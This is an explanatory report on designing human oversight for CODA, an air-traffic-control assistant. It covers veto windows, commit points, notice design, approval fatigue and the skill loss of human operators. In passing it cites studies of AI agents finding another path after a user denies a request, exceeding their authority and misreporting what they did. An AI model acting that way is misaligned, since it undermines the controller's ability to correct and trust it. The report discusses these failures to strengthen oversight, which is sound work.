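Controlling CODA requires both human oversight and system controllability. A working document on vehicle regulation, summarised by the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes the two. Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, understand, intervene in and override outputs that affect safety. System controllability is the ability of someone or something outside the system to influence its behaviour and prevent harm. An assistant that obeyed every cancel command instantly would score well on system controllability, even if its notices came too fast for anyone to use the command.

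### From notice to commit point

Suppose CODA is in Proactive-Strong and an aircraft needs a new transponder code, which the assistant will send to the pilot as a standard text message. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | Event | What the controller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assistant gives notice that it will take the task, and the veto window opens | Veto the transfer and keep the task |
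| 10:00:15 | The veto window closes, and the task moves to the assistant | Reclaim the task and cancel the message |
| 10:00:40 | The assistant sends the message, which is the commit point | Reclaim the task and correct the result |

Before the commit point, a veto and a reclaim have the same practical effect. As Veyrié and colleagues describe it, the task card moves back to the controller's side, the assistant cancels the action and the log records the event. After the commit point, reclaiming the task does not undo the action. The controller takes over and makes any correction through normal procedures, which here means sending another code to a pilot who may already have entered the first one.

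The 25 seconds between the end of the veto window and the commit point come from a suggestion at the last workshop that controllers should be able to take back a task CODA has not started. Controllers would lose this time if CODA started work as soon as the window closed, so designers can give them more time by delaying the start of tasks that are not urgent.

It is less clear who owns the task during the veto window. Veyrié and colleagues say that the controller sees a change of ownership and can veto it, but also that the task moves to CODA after a grace period. If the pilot asks about the code at 10:00:08, somebody has to deal with it. Leaving the task with the controller until the window closes would prevent each side from assuming the other has it.

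Some tasks have several commit points. To prepare a handover, an assistant might fill in the transfer conditions, send them to the next sector and then mark the item as done. A controller who takes the task back halfway needs to see which steps the assistant has finished, or they may repeat or skip one. The controllers asked for a CODA symbol next to any value the assistant had changed, which would help them see this.

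The policy must also specify how long a veto lasts. After a veto, the task is still pending and the mode is still Proactive-Strong, so the published rules don't prevent the assistant from giving notice again a moment later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions about AI agents, describes a similar problem with agents looking for another path after a user denies a request. A veto should keep the assistant away from the task, by any route, until the controller releases it.

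### What the controller needs to see

Veyrié and colleagues drew five questions from the workshops and attached a short cue to each.

| Question | What the display shows | In the transponder example |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A change of mode, ownership or eligibility, or a new proposal | The assistant is about to take a task |
| Which flight or task? | The flight, the task, and its present and next owner | The code change for this flight, moving from controller to assistant |
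| Why now? | The local reason, such as traffic or task load | High task load |
| What happens next? | The next state if the controller does nothing, with a countdown | The task moves in 15 seconds and the message goes in 40 |
| What can I do? | The available actions | Veto, or reclaim before the message goes |

A short notice appears automatically, and the controller can open a panel for more detail. The controllers preferred this to fuller explanations. The time limit supports their preference, because a 24-word notice takes six seconds to read at 240 words a minute, longer than the veto window in the prototype they saw. *Let the Agent Do It?* also concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier.

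If space is short, designers should probably first shorten the explanation of why the assistant is acting now. High task load explains why the assistant is taking tasks in general, but a controller deciding whether to veto needs to know what will happen to this flight.

The wording of a notice also matters. One controller said of the task codes on the screen that controllers need to know "what each thing means". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that work on a user's computer. Their approval prompts show the command to be run but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code the script contains. For CODA, "Send new code 4521 to the pilot" would be a better notice than a label for the type of task.

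### Five seconds, ten or fifteen

The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a transfer. At the last workshop, they called this "much too short" and said "10 is better, 15 even better". Veyrié and colleagues responded by requiring a longer or configurable window and the right to reclaim a task until the commit point. Only two expert controllers attended that session, and nobody timed their responses. Their objection is a good reason to abandon the five-second window, but it doesn't show that 15 seconds is enough.

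A simple model shows how much the length could matter. Response times usually include a few very slow ones, which a lognormal distribution can represent. Suppose the median response is six seconds and the spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time, is 0.5. The share of vetoes that arrive within *t* seconds is then

Φ(ln(*t* / 6) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table shows what happens if the controller is talking to a pilot for the first four seconds and only then starts to respond.

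| Veto window | Vetoes in time, controller free at once | Vetoes in time, controller busy for 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 36% | Almost none |
| 10 seconds | 85% | 50% |
| 15 seconds | 97% | 89% |

With these invented response times, a five-second window would be too short for most vetoes even when the controller was free. The window would have to be about 19 seconds for 99% of vetoes to arrive in time. The percentages leave out unwanted transfers that the controller never notices, so the real protection would be weaker. With these percentages in the earlier comparison of asking and acting, lengthening the window from five to fifteen seconds would lower the certainty the assistant needs before acting from 84% to 68%.

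Software could pause the countdown while the controller is transmitting. It would only have to detect that the controller is holding down the transmit key, without interpreting speech.

Notices are harder to judge in time when several arrive at once. If three arrive together and each takes eight seconds to judge, the controller needs 24 seconds for all three, and even a fifteen-second window is long enough only for the first. This is likely to happen just after the assistant enters Proactive-Strong, when several tasks are already waiting. The assistant could space out its notices or start each countdown when the previous one ends.

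Cancelling also takes time. Six separate cancellations at three seconds each take 18 seconds, so grouping tasks by flight or type is as useful for taking them back as for approving them.

A longer window delays every transfer, but most routine tasks can wait another ten seconds. A task that can't wait fifteen seconds is probably too urgent for the controller's silence to count as consent.

### Cars that start their own manoeuvres

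Drivers are beginning to face a similar arrangement under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems that help to steer and manoeuvre a car. Under the original text on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible and the system must not impair the driver's control of the vehicle.

Later amendments let the car do more on its own. The first series became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It introduced provisions for manoeuvres that the system starts itself and for skipping some requests to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft second series and submitted it for a vote in June.

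In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, criticises the January draft. The Council says the rules would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. The driver would remain legally responsible for everything the car does. This is close to CODA's Proactive-Strong.

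A driver who is watching the road can see the manoeuvre begin, whereas a controller may miss a notice on a separate screen. But the driver has much less time to respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, a driver who took six seconds to respond would travel more than 200 metres in that time. Steering back halfway through a lane change may also be dangerous. Notice before the manoeuvre is therefore especially valuable.

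According to ETSC, the main safeguard is the system's check that the driver is looking ahead. CODA's published rules have no equivalent condition for a transfer. Designers could add one by counting silence as consent only after the controller has looked at the notice. This would protect a controller who was watching the radar instead. ETSC objects that looking at the road does not guarantee attention, and a controller could likewise glance at the notice without thinking about it.

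GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* also records doubts among governments. At the January meeting, Norway's representative said the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before amending them. The task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses and is not meant to correct safety deficiencies in earlier ones. This explains the frequent amendments but is not evidence that drivers can supervise the new manoeuvres.

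### How a veto becomes nominal

Even a long veto window protects controllers only if they use it to check the transfer, and checking takes time. In an invented example, the assistant takes 40 tasks an hour and the controller spends eight seconds checking each one, or 320 seconds in total. Doing the same tasks by hand would take 12 seconds each, or 480 seconds, so delegation saves 160 seconds an hour. If the controller vetoes four of the transfers and does those tasks by hand, the saving falls to 112 seconds. A small saving would fit the 2025 simulation, in which workload did not fall significantly.

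A controller who lets every transfer through unread saves the full 480 seconds, three times as much as one who checks them all. The temptation to stop checking grows as the assistant improves. If one transfer in 50 is wrong, the controller spends 400 seconds checking per mistake. If one in 500 is wrong, that rises to 4,000 seconds, more than an hour, and the controller encounters a mistake only once every twelve and a half hours of work.

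*Who Should Do What?*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, models how people who want to limit their effort adjust it to an AI's accuracy. A coordinator assigns each task to the AI, to a person, or to the AI with a person reviewing its work. The coordinator needs an assignment that still works after the person has adjusted. For CODA, a veto rate measured with today's assistant may therefore not hold for a more accurate version.

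The operator may also stop making an effort before the organisation wants them to. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who tries to complete as many successful projects as possible and a firm that also pays for the AI used on each one. The worker ignores that cost and stops contributing effort while the firm would still want it. The parallel with controllers is loose because they do not choose how many aircraft to handle. But a controller puts in all the effort of checking, while the next sector and the pilots bear part of the harm from a mistake.

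Less checking doesn't necessarily make the arrangement less safe overall. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 transfers are wrong and the controller catches 90% of them, so two get through. If a better assistant makes only two mistakes per 1,000 and the controller stops checking, two still get through, even though the veto no longer catches anything.

The arrangement fails when the assistant is less reliable than usual. If a thunderstorm pushes its mistakes back up to 20 per 1,000 and the controller has stopped checking, all 20 get through instead of two. Whether a nominal veto is dangerous therefore depends heavily on how much the assistant's reliability varies, which an average error rate can't show.

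### What people approve

Recent studies of AI agents give some idea of how people supervise them in practice, but they mostly test prompts that ask a user for permission rather than vetoes.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% of the overreaching agent actions they were prompted about in a human-in-the-loop condition, 46% in an automated one and 67% when they had written their own permission policies. Policy writers were asked only about actions their policies had not already settled, so their higher approval rate does not prove that writing a policy makes people careless.

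But the written policies gave less protection overall. Among the first 94 eligible participants, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop condition (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points), though only 16 participants wrote policies. The result still counts against assuming that controllers could protect themselves by setting rules before a shift. They would need to try their rules on realistic cases first.

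People also avoid prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Some users switched off the prompts because they would have had to answer hundreds in a session. These reports can't show how often review succeeds, since people seldom report an agent that behaved well.

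Operators may also be worst at noticing the most severe failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from users' expectations, such as exceeding their authority or misreporting what they did. Participants thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than people who had not.

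These are opinions about noticing, and Mittal and colleagues did not test detection itself. But if the pattern holds for controllers, a test with ordinary mistakes would overstate how well the veto protects against serious ones. It would also be worth showing controllers examples of bad transfers during training.

Repeated approval is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people may approve out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and warns against assuming that they want the system to decide next time. An assistant that takes more initiative after a hundred unopposed transfers may be doing so because the controller has stopped reading the notices.

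### Fewer checks, in better places

One remedy is to ask people to check fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as they receive more requests, and finds that sending them more actions can make outcomes less safe. The results come from modelling on scored data, not from tests with human reviewers.

Checking fewer transfers can prevent more harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten of the 40 hourly transfers account for 80% of the possible harm. A controller who checks only those ten and catches 90% of the mistakes among them prevents 72% of the harm. If checking all 40 tires the controller so much that they catch only half the mistakes, they prevent 50%. The shorter list also takes 80 seconds to check instead of 320. But the designers have to choose the right ten. If the ten they choose account for only half the harm, checking them prevents 45%, less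 than checking all 40 would.

The choice can depend on whether a task can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends stricter terms for irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting it. In the transponder example, the assistant could prepare the message without interrupting the controller and ask for approval before sending it.

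Requiring approval before sending would change what Proactive-Strong means, since the automation could no longer send a message just because the controller hadn't objected. To keep the mode predictable, designers would have to apply the same rule to every task: the automation can prepare freely but must ask before anything leaves the workstation. The controller would have fewer notices to read but more questions to answer, so the change would save effort only if many delegated tasks never reached the point of sending.

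Controllers could also review several tasks together before a rush. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative to approving each action. CODA might list the eight tasks it is likely to take in the next ten minutes and let the controller remove any they want to do themselves. The controller would then check the tasks during a quieter period, when they can still think about why one should wait. The list would go out of date as traffic changed, so any task added later would need its own notice.

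A limit on the number of transfers would protect the controller's attention more directly. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management and ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The equivalent for CODA is the number of transfers a controller can check in an hour. At eight seconds each, a limit of 15 an hour would keep checking to two minutes. The assistant would have to choose the 15 most useful transfers and leave the other tasks with the controller.

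Other people can do some of the checking later. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and change the system to prevent future harm. A safety team that reviewed a sample of the week's transfers would be too late to stop any of them, but it could find that the assistant often took coordination tasks too early. This review would not take any of the controller's attention during a rush.

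### Work left to people

None of these remedies helps if the controller can no longer recognise a bad transfer or do the task by hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents, and add that people who learn a job with such agents may never become experts in it. Their argument draws on research in several fields, but it doesn't show how quickly an experienced controller would lose the ability to handle routine coordination.

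Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and using procedures that preserve their skills. Controllers recommended moderate use of CODA, but Veyrié and colleagues do not specify how much work this would leave to the controllers.

Controllers can keep some tasks for practice without spending much extra time. With the earlier figures, a controller who kept ten of the 40 tasks would spend 12 seconds doing each one instead of eight seconds checking it, so the time saved by delegation would fall from 160 seconds an hour to 120. Practice might also make controllers quicker at judging the transfers they still check.

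Which tasks the assistant leaves to the controller affects both the controller's skill and the assistant's predictability. If the assistant left every fourth task, the controller might assume that the assistant had taken it. Scattered tasks would also give little practice in keeping track of several at once. An organisation could schedule whole periods in Manual during moderate traffic, so that controllers know they must do every task. They could practise busier traffic in a simulator with the assistant switched off, where instructors could also check whether the controllers' unaided performance was getting worse.
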